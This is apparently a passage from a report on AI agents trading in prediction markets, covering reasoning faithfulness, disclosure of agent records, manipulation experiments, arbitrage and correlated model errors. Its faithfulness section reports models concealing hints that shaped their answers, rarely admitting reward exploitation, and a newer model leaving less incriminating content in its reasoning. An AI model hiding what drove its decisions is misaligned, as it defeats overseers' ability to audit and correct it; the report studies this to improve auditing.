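*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used a language model to score other models' forecasts on five criteria, including their choice of sources and whether the reasoning supported the stated probability. Human raters scored 170 of the forecasts without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of scores differed by less than half a point on average, on a scale with a maximum of 4. This suggests that software can do a first check of many reasoning records. A high score means that the reasoning looks sound, but it doesn't show that the reasoning produced the forecast.

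### Do the written reasons match the computation?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran the best-known experiment on whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their results and extends the test to other models. Chen's team added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training an agent on its trading profits could cause the same problem, because it also rewards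 results rather than honest explanations.

Young tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then once with each kind of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer. In those cases, another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer. A second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

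| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

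The models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints by the single judge's count and 82.6% by the other method's. On the single judge's count, individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge more hints. The two counts differ most for the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present the opinion as a reason for their answer.

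These percentages depend on how the test is designed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. None of these percentages can be applied directly to a trading agent. The low score in the first row is still worrying, because many agents read their own notes from earlier sessions, which is much like being told what they answered before.

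The tests also show why an operator should save the long working text that many models write before their final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its working texts and none of its final answers. The omissions are not necessarily concealment, since a short answer has less room for explanation. An operator who saves only the final answer still loses much of the evidence, but some developers give customers only a summary of the working text.

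*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look more closely at one option and find a good argument for it. That argument would be a real part of how the model reached its answer, even though the explanation is incomplete. The paper's experiments used three fairly small models, so they offer limited evidence about the systems that trade today. Even if the reasoning is faithful, leaving out a rumour that moved the forecast is a problem for a reviewer.

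### Experiments on a forecasting model

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested faithfulness on forecasts of real events. The researchers gave Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small forecasting model, questions with a set of news articles. They then removed one article at a time, reran the model, and checked whether the forecast and the written reasoning changed.

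Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same articles, so a reader of the reasoning would have had no sign that the article mattered. The true rate could be higher or lower than 23%. The researchers averaged only three runs per version, so some of the changes in probability may be due to chance. They also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a small but important edit.

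The model disclosed its use of misleading articles much more often. The researchers added one invented article to each of 489 questions. The model accepted and cited the false evidence for 81.2% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it for only 2.5%. A reasoning record would therefore usually help a reviewer find the false source, but only after the agent had relied on it.

In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the model answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. On the main set of questions, 67% of its immediate answers matched the answer it most often gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For most questions, the model seems to have largely settled on an answer before it wrote any reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an earlier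 study with a similar finding. Two of that study's authors also worked on the forecasting experiments, so the two results are not fully independent.

A model's recorded reasons may still be relevant if it relied on the same evidence when it settled on its answer, but they are less useful as a history of how it decided. A careful discussion of both sides does not show that the model was undecided when it began.

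Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. When they added or removed an article, the probe correctly predicted 84% of the time whether the forecast would rise or fall. In the 107 cases where the written reasoning had not changed, it was right 78.5% of the time. Probes could therefore supplement reasoning records, but only for someone with access to the model's internals, which most operators who rent a model don't have. The result needs independent confirmation because the researchers work for Eternis, which built the forecaster, and Goodfire, whose AI research system ran the experiments.

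### Newer models may be harder to monitor

Written reasoning may not become more informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning is less able to tell what the model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI's more detailed document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

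The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that the company has found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Astra may therefore behave better as a trader but leave less useful records when something goes wrong. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

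One such method is to rerun the agent with something changed. In the transport bill example, a reviewer could correct the agent's reading of the settlement rule and run it ten more times with the same sources and model version. If the probability drops from about 90% to about 20%, the misreading very likely caused the trade, whatever reasons the agent gave. The reviewer could also remove one source at a time, as Sarfati and colleagues did. The saved inputs are more useful here than the agent's explanation. The test can't be run if the developer has withdrawn the model version, which is one reason to run it soon after a disputed trade.

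### What disclosure costs

When an agent publishes its reasons for a trade, other traders can act on them. Suppose an agent's research shows that a contract priced at 60 cents is worth 70, and it plans to buy 10,000 contracts. If it could buy them all at 60 cents, its expected profit would be $1,000. If it must publish its reasons after buying the first 1,000, other traders might push the price to 68 cents before it buys the rest, and its expected profit would fall to $280. Publication helps people who use the price as a forecast, because the price becomes accurate sooner. But if it regularly removes 72% of the expected profit from research, operators will do less research.

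An agent's instructions apply to every future trade, so operators would probably resist publishing them as strongly as trading firms resisted handing over source code.

Published reasons can also make traders less independent. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that explanations written by language models changed how plausible both people and other models considered answers to commonsense questions. Arguments for an implausible wrong answer made people rate it more highly. The experiments did not involve markets or money, but published arguments could influence traders in the same way. Suppose ten agents study a question separately, and the first publishes a persuasive argument for a forecast that is 10 points too high. If the other nine are right on average but move halfway towards that forecast, their average forecast will be 5 points too high.

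Some operators may publish reasons in order to mislead. Agents that read their competitors' records could treat a false claim as evidence, much as the model in the forecasting experiment usually accepted an invented article. A hash doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that the text is unaltered. An exchange could punish false factual statements in required records, such as a quotation that does not appear in the cited source, but a misleading argument built from true facts would be much harder to punish. Operators can reduce the risk by having their agents treat competitors' records as advertising and check every claim against another source.

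### Who should see the record, and when

| | Published with the trade | Published after settlement | Available only to the exchange and regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a misread rule | Any trader can find it and correct the price | Anyone can find it, but too late for that market | Staff can find it if they read the record |
| Copying | Immediate | Only methods that work in later markets | None, unless someone leaks the records |
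| Herding | Likely | Little effect on that market | None |
| Misleading competitors | Possible while they can still trade | Little to gain in that market | Not possible through the record |
| People available to review | All traders and researchers | All traders and researchers | A limited staff |

Immediate publication is the only option that lets other traders catch an agent's mistake early. If the transport bill record had been public at 14:10, another trader could have noticed the missing signature and sold YES contracts before the mistake spread to other buyers. Immediate publication would suit a market funded by a sponsor who mainly wants a good forecast, since the sponsor could also pay for the research. On an ordinary exchange, the loss of profit would probably drive away the agents with the best information.

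Keeping records private protects that information, but reviewing them requires a lot of staff. The six models in Prediction Arena made 2,916 Kalshi trades in 57 days, or about 51 a day. At ten minutes per record, reviewing them all would take one person eight and a half hours a day. An exchange with thousands of agents could read only a sample, plus the records of trades that someone had questioned.

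Delayed publication is probably the best default. The exchange would receive a hash with each order and could demand the full record at any time, for example after a suspicious price movement. The public would see the reasons after settlement, while the operator's instructions and code would stay with the exchange.

The delay would have to vary by market. Metaculus's 2024 questions closed to forecasts after 24 hours, and the reasons became public then. On a contract about an election two years away, waiting for settlement would hide a systematic error for most of that time. The exchange could instead publish the record 30 days after the agent closes its position, with an upper limit of perhaps six months. In daily temperature markets, a method published after today's settlement could be copied tomorrow. A delay of several months would protect the method and still let researchers look for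 errors that recur across hundreds of forecasts.

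## How other traders push a wrong price back

A market can correct a bad trade without anyone reading the trader's reasons or knowing their name. In the earlier example of an automated market maker with b = 100, a mistaken trader bought enough YES shares to push the price from 0.50 to 0.60. If a second trader who knows the true chance is 50% then buys the same number of NO shares for $18.23, the price returns to 0.50, because buying NO has the same effect on the price as selling YES.

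| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | +$18.23 | −$22.31 | −$2.04 |
| Second trader | −$18.23 | +$22.31 | +$2.04 |
| Sponsor | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first trader's expected loss becomes the second's expected gain. The sponsor pays nothing, because the price ends where it began.

Halving a price error cuts the expected reward for correcting it to about a quarter. Moving the price from 0.55 back to 0.50 earns an expected 50 cents, while moving it back from 0.51 earns only 2 cents. Small errors can persist because finding them costs more than correcting them earns.

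On an order book, a manipulator who wants to hold the price at 60 cents when a contract's expected value is 50 cents must buy every contract that others will sell at 60, and loses an average of 10 cents on each. If informed traders sell 100,000 contracts, holding the price costs $10,000 in expected losses, which some manipulators would pay. The cost of holding a false price depends on how many traders notice it, how sure they are that it is false, and how much money they will tie up until settlement.

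### Why a manipulator can make a price more accurate

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that manipulators can make prices more accurate by making research more profitable. They adapted a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which an informed trader and people who trade for unrelated reasons all place orders. Market makers see only the total of these orders, so they can't tell how much of it came from the informed trader. They set the price at their best estimate of the contract's value given that total. Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target of their own.

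If everyone knows that a manipulator tends to push the price up, market makers expect the extra purchases and discount them, so the average push has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's orders still adds noise, but it also lets an informed trader trade more without revealing what it knows.

A simplified version, which takes the manipulator's orders as given, shows how this can help. In Kyle's basic model, a single fully informed trader has an expected profit of

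σ_v × σ_u / 2

Here σ_v is the standard deviation of the contract's value before anyone does research, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. With σ_v at 10 cents and σ_u at 1,000 contracts, a trader who does the research earns $50. If a manipulator adds unpredictable orders that also have a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts, the combined standard deviation rises to 1,414 contracts and the trader's profit rises to about $71.

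If the research costs $60, it is worth doing only when the manipulator is present. Once someone does the research, the price reflects half of the initial variance in the contract's value, however much noise there is, because market makers and the informed trader both adjust to the noise. The market is then more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator. If the research cost only $40, someone would have done it anyway, and the manipulator would not affect accuracy.

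The argument depends on some generous assumptions. Other traders must know that a manipulator may be present and must be right, on average, about which way it pushes the price. A manipulator that nobody expects can still move the price. The argument also assumes that the informed trader has unlimited money and doesn't mind risk, and that the question is one traders can investigate. Finally, the result concerns average accuracy, so a newspaper that quotes the price on a given day may still quote a bad one.

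Hanson, Oprea and David Porter had already tested manipulation in a laboratory, in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). Participants received different clues about the value of an asset and then traded it. In some sessions, certain participants had a financial incentive to distort the price. These participants made biased offers, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade, and the market price was no less accurate.

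The laboratory evidence is encouraging but limited. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out that laboratory studies can usually run only a handful of markets, and that the traders are typically students with simplified information about abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn. Traders on a real event rarely know what information the others have, or whether anyone has good information.

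### Random bets on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on Manifold, a prediction market site where about 10,000 active users traded in a play currency called Mana. Users could not cash out their Mana, but they could donate it to charity at a rate of 100 Mana to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first group they bought YES until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought NO until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing.

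The experiment used yes-or-no questions with at least 10 traders and excluded markets that were less than a week old or closely related to another in the sample. It recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the YES and NO groups must come from the bets or from chance.

| Time after the bets | Gap between YES and NO groups | Share of the push reversed |
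|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days, all markets | 5.6 points | 44% |
| 60 days, unresolved markets only | 5.9 points | 41% |

Other traders pushed prices partway back, but more than half of the distortion remained after two months. In unresolved markets, the 95% confidence interval for the distortion remaining at 60 days was roughly 3.6 to 8.1 points. The amount of reversion is uncertain, but the remaining effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

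The Manifold result contradicts the earlier view that the effects of manipulation disappear almost at once. In a 1998 experiment, Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect vanished within around 20 minutes. But a horse race ends the same afternoon, and Camerer withdrew his bets, whereas the Manifold bets stayed in place.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders treat the price as evidence. A trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance and sees a price of 55% may conclude that someone else knows something, and raise their estimate. In a simulation with 11 traders who ignored the price when forming beliefs, about 40% of a 5-point push eventually disappeared. When the traders gave the price 80% of the weight in their beliefs, only 16% of the push disappeared. When they based their beliefs entirely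 on the price, the whole push remained, because nobody had a reason to trade against it.

In this model, even traders who learn nothing from the price stop betting before they fully restore it, because they are cautious and have limited money. More traders bring more money, and with 61 of them the simulated reversion rose to 82%.

The real markets showed a similar pattern. The next table compares reversion after one week in markets with more and less of each feature, divided at the median for most features. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature were unrelated to reversion.

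| Feature | Reversion with more of it | Reversion with less of it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours (some or none) | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question on Metaculus (yes or no) | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the first passes the usual 5% test. The researchers also did not assign these features at random, so a busy market may recover faster for another reason, such as an easier question to research. The Metaculus result is especially plausible because a trader who can look up a separate forecast has less need to guess what a price movement means.

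Manifold's bots look for mispriced contracts and account for a large portion of trading on the site, but most of the distortion survived. One reason may be that traders had almost nothing to gain by correcting it. The study excluded any market that would cost more than 200 Mana to move, which is worth $2 in charitable donations. If a $2 trade pushed a price 5 points from 0.50, the expected profit from reversing it would be about 10 cents.

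A follow-up experiment used a currency that users could redeem for dollars. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in 110 such markets, spending an average of $15.72 per market. The gap between the markets they pushed toward YES and those they pushed toward NO started at 8 points, then fell to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days, a 42% drop. Manifold then closed these markets, which ended the experiment.

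Prices reverted faster in the markets that used redeemable currency than in the main experiment, but those markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, reversion was 43% with redeemable currency and 51% with Mana. The samples are too small to show whether real money speeds up correction.

Both experiments used small markets, so they can't show how quickly a presidential election market on Polymarket would recover. A large market has more traders watching it, but Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a push of a given size could last longer there, because it takes more money to undo and because an expensive trade looks more like an informed trader's. Rasooly and Rozzi also made only one bet per market, while a determined manipulator could keep buying.

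### A rich trader who won't change its mind

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a trader of this kind at the University of Oxford. Their market has 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a rich trader with a fixed and mistaken opinion. In every round, each ordinary trader receives a noisy signal of the true value, updates its estimate and places an order. The price then changes according to this rule:

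new price = old price + a × D/K

In each round, the price changes by a × D/K, where D is the number of contracts traders want to buy minus the number they want to sell, K is the total number in all orders, and a is the most the price can move in one round. If traders want to buy 600 contracts and sell 400, and a is 0.05, the price rises by 0.05 × 200/1,000, or one cent.

The price stops moving when buying and selling balance. Smart and colleagues derive the error at that point by assuming that each trader's order is proportional to its money and to the gap between its estimate and the price. If the whale has a share r of all the money, values the contract at W, and everyone else on average has the true value v, the orders balance when

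(1 − r)(v − price) + r(W − price) = 0

which gives

price − v = r(W − v)

The price is an average of traders' valuations weighted by their wealth, as it is among Kelly bettors. The error in the price therefore equals the whale's share of the money times the error in its valuation. A whale with 40% of the money who values a contract worth 50 cents at 60 cents would hold the price at 54 cents.

In the simulations, a whale whose estimate was only 10 points wrong needed about 40% of all the money to cause what the researchers call meaningful error. They take this as a sign of resilience, but the 40% threshold depends on how wrong the whale is, and the formula has no threshold. A manipulator who acts as if the event were certain, and so values the contract at $1, could move the price from 50 to 55 cents with 10% of the money and to 60 cents with 20%.

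Under the formula, the distortion lasts as long as the whale keeps its opinion and its share of the money, although Smart and colleagues describe it as temporary. Trading losses should reduce that share, and well-informed traders in the simulation did earn more when a whale was present. But a whale with outside income can replace what it loses, just as an operator can refill a losing agent's account.

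The researchers also let ordinary traders herd, or move their estimates towards the market price. Each trader gave the price a weight between 0 and 1 and gave the remaining weight to its own estimate. With a whale holding 30% of the money, weights of up to about a half barely slowed the price's recovery. At a weight of 1, the error faded more slowly and the price began to swing up and down.

Herding did less harm here than in the Manifold model because the simulated traders received new evidence about the true value in every round. Even when a trader gave the price half the weight, this evidence kept pulling its estimate back towards the true value. Opinion polls might provide such evidence in an election market, but many questions produce none for months. The simulation's result therefore probably applies best to events that people can observe as they develop.

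### What arbitrage programs repair

Traders can spot some price errors without knowing anything about the event, because the prices contradict each other. In an election with three candidates, for example, the YES contracts might cost 45, 35 and 15 cents. Exactly one contract will pay $1, so a trader who buys all three for 95 cents makes 5 cents whoever wins. These purchases raise the prices until they add up to about a dollar. If the prices add up to more than a dollar, a trader can instead profit by buying NO on every candidate.

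*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from contradictory prices on Polymarket. The study covered markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. In 7,051 of 17,218 contracts (41%), YES and NO on the same question together appeared at least once to cost noticeably less than the dollar they were certain to pay.

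Some of those moments may not have been real opportunities. The researchers inferred prices from completed trades and carried the last price forward for up to two and a half hours, so an apparent gap could come from comparing a new price with an old one. The $40 million estimate is more informative because it measures profits that traders took. It includes profits made by people as well as programs, but the work suits software because orders on an order book fill one at a time, and a trader who buys two of the three contracts and misses the third has an ordinary bet instead of a guaranteed profit.

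Contradictions can also arise between separate markets. If one market prices a Democratic win in a state at 48 cents, while the contracts in another market for every possible Democratic margin of victory add up to 52 cents, at least one is wrong. A program has to interpret the questions to detect this. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model examine 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections. It flagged 1,576 pairs as related, an automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual review confirmed only 13. The model often treated weaker connections, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the presidency, as strict logical ones. An agent that had traded on all 374 pairs as if they were safe would mostly have been placing risky bets.

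*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) gives a much smaller total of $1.12 million. It counts only two strategies, both in markets with several mutually exclusive outcomes, so the two estimates don't conflict. Its finding about which contradictions last is more useful.

Polymarket lets traders convert certain sets of NO contracts into cash and YES contracts at any time. With three candidates A, B and C, a NO on A plus a NO on B is worth exactly $1 plus a YES on C:

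| Winner | NO on A + NO on B | $1 + YES on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $1 |
| C | $2 | $2 |

If the two NO contracts cost $1.15 together and a YES on C sells for 20 cents, a program can buy the pair, convert it into $1 and a YES on C, and sell the YES for a 5-cent profit within seconds. Polymarket offers no conversion in the other direction, so a trader who buys YES on all three candidates for 95 cents usually has to wait for settlement to collect the dollar.

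In order-book records from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found that contradictions of the first kind were much rarer than those of the second. Limited evidence suggests that the first kind also disappeared faster. Trades that used the conversion made all but $32,000 of the $1.12 million in profits. The two kinds may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with traders correcting prices more readily when they get their money back at once.

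Arbitrage makes prices consistent but not necessarily accurate. If the prices of an event's three possible outcomes are 50, 30 and 20 cents, they add up to a dollar, so no arbitrage program would trade, even if the true chances are 20%, 30% and 50%.

Arbitrage can spread an error. Suppose the three candidates' correct prices are 45, 35 and 20 cents, and a manipulator pushes the first to 54. The prices now add up to $1.09, so arbitrage programs sell all three. If each falls by 3 cents, they end up at 51, 32 and 17. The prices add up to $1 again, but the first is still 6 cents too high and the other two are now each 3 cents too low. Arbitrage between exchanges can likewise pull an accurate price on Kalshi towards a distorted one on Polymarket. Only traders with an independent view of the election can correct the remaining error, and they won't if most of them are AI agents that share the same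 mistake.

### When settlement is years away

Buying all three candidates for a total of 95 cents earns 5.3%. That is an excellent return if the election is next week, but over two years it comes to 2.6% a year, less than a savings account might pay. The expected profit from correcting an error doesn't grow with time, but the return the trader could earn elsewhere does. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) calls the resulting loss of trading and accuracy the long-horizon problem.

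The problem is worst for unlikely events. For example, a YES contract that settles in two years might trade at 10 cents when the event's true chance is 5%. To correct the price, a trader buys NO for 90 cents and expects to receive 95, a return of 5.6% over the two years. A safe investment at 4% a year would return about 8%. The NO contract beats that only if it costs less than 88 cents, so the YES price could rise to 12 cents before this trader had a reason to act.

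An error in the other direction is much easier to fix. If the YES price were 2 cents, a buyer would tie up only 2 cents for an expected payment of 5 cents. When an event is unlikely, traders therefore correct a price that is too low more readily than one that is too high. The reverse is true for likely events, so the prices of contracts far from settlement tend to drift towards 50 cents. A trader can sell at a profit before settlement, but only if other traders correct the price first.

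Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions. When Maresca was writing in February 2026, the rates were 3.25% and 4% respectively. These policies are too recent to have produced much evidence from long-running markets, so Maresca tested the idea with 400 simulated sessions. In each one, ten GPT-5.2 agents started with $10,000 and traded a contract for ten rounds. The event the contract was based on had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. The agents did not know this, but each saw the results of 200 random draws with the same probability. They could invest any remaining cash in a safe asset or a risky one.

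The event would settle in either four days or two years. Over two years, the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one an average of 20%.

| Settlement | Interest on positions | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market | Gap between best buy and sell offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% | 1.3 cents |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 2.7 cents |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74.4% | 1.1 cents |
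| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% | 2.3 cents |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error. Interest removed about 83% of that increase. The gap between prices and the agents' beliefs grew by almost as much as the error, which suggests that the agents had detected that the price was wrong and chose not to trade on it.

The effect on accuracy is surprisingly small. Maresca had expected an effect of about 6 points, based on a theoretical model, and a 2013 study of real trades by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days left. Maresca suggests that earlier estimates may not have separated the cost of waiting from the difficulty of forecasting distant events. Accuracy was also unusually easy to achieve in the experiment because every agent had good evidence, all ten ran on the same model, and nobody was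 trying to distort the price. Under those conditions, even a little trading could bring the price close to the truth.

The change in participation could matter more when there is a manipulator. In the two-year sessions, the agents had about $17,000 in the market without interest and about $62,000 with it. A manipulator who arrived with $20,000 would supply 54% of the money without interest and 24% with it. The formula from the Oxford simulation implies that the manipulator would move the price more than twice as far without interest. This overstates the difference, because a badly wrong price would lead agents to put some of their uninvested money back in. Maresca also expects higher participation to make manipulation harder, but did not test this.

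The exchanges pay interest on a position's current market value, so a trader who bets against a manipulator earns less interest the further the manipulator pushes the price. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 NO contracts at 50 cents to correct a price, and a manipulator then pushes YES from 50 to 75 cents. The NO contracts are now worth $250 instead of $500, so at 4% the trader earns interest at a rate of $10 a year instead of $20. An exchange could avoid this by paying interest on what the trader originally spent.

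## Errors that many AI agents share, and how to detect them

Other traders can correct a wrong price only if they don't share the mistake behind it. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents and fifty AI agents all value it at 60. None of them will sell at 58 cents and some will buy, so they help keep the price wrong. Agents can make the same error without coordinating because they run on the same model, read the same news or follow similar prompts.

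### How many forecasters fifty agents are worth

Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the error of each of n agents has variance s², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the error in their average forecast is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging the forecasts of more agents reduces the error from their independent mistakes, but not the error from mistakes they share. If a single agent is typically off by 10 points, the average of 50 agents with independent errors is typically off by 1.4. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.6, the average is typically off by 7.8, which is not much better than one agent alone.

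Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate. With r = 0.6, fifty agents are about as accurate as 1.6 independent forecasters.

| Error correlation r | 10 agents | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

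The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every agent's forecast is also 5 points too high on every question, the average stays 5 points too high however many agents there are.

How far an error distorts a market price depends on how much money the mistaken traders have, not how many of them there are. Smart and colleagues simulated a rich, mistaken trader. Fifty agents that share an error would distort the price as much as that trader if together they held the same share of the money, but an exchange that looked only for a single large account would find nothing unusual.

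Agreement between agents does no harm when they are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as the models' share grew, and agreement between the models sped up this improvement when their shared information was accurate.

### Measured correlations between models

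*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another test with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

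Models with the same developer or the same underlying design agreed more often on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Operators who upgrade to better models may therefore make their agents more alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was right.

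In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, $100 each to trade through a logarithmic market maker. The copies bet on exam questions about common misconceptions rather than on future events. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone, a difference within the margin of error. Using 40 copies did not help.

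Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer people prefer. In one model family, it raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. They acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation, because models learn the same misconceptions from the same text.

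The most quoted error correlation for forecasts of real events is an average of 0.77, from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and Spiro concludes from their errors that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of the questions resolve Yes, and two forecasters independently give random probabilities centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't.

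All three models overestimated the chance of Yes, GPT-4o by 11.8 points, Claude by 7.1 and Gemini by 14.0. Averaging their forecasts would still leave a bias of about 11 points.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared newer models' forecasts directly with each other, using questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for bots. The strongest models made very similar forecasts, although Grok 4 stood somewhat apart. Good forecasters should agree to some extent, so this result doesn't distinguish shared errors from shared knowledge. None of these studies measures r for the agents that trade today, so 0.6 is only a plausible value.

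### When agents have different information

Even if each agent knows something the others don't, the market price may fail to combine what they know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this with three agents at a time. Each started with £1,000, and they took turns trading with a logarithmic market maker for 3, 6 or 9 rounds. The contract paid £1 if a fictional company's profits exceeded a target. The outcome depended on three facts, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million, each with a 50% chance of being true.

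Each agent received private signals about one or two of the facts. The combined signals were always enough to answer the question, and everyone knew which facts each agent had learned about. The prompts also listed past trades and how far various orders would move the price, so poor arithmetic was unlikely to be the obstacle.

| Difficulty | Each agent's private information | YES pays if | True facts | Correct final price, best four teams in January | Correct final price, April teams |
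|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All three | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | First two | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All three | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | All three | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The last two columns show how often the final price was within 10 points of the correct value.

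In the hard version, the first agent learns that its fact is true. There is a 25% chance that the other two facts are both true, so it should move the price to 0.25. The second agent can infer that the first fact is true, because otherwise the price would have gone to 0. It also knows that its own fact is true, so it should move the price to 0.50. The third agent can infer in the same way that the other two facts are true, and should buy until the price is close to 1.

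The very hard version requires agents to learn from a price that doesn't change. Each agent knows every fact except one, and the one it is missing decides the outcome. The first two agents should both leave the price at 0.50. If the third fact were false, the second agent could have worked out the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. Since it didn't, the third agent can conclude that the third fact is true. All three facts are therefore true, so the contract is worthless.

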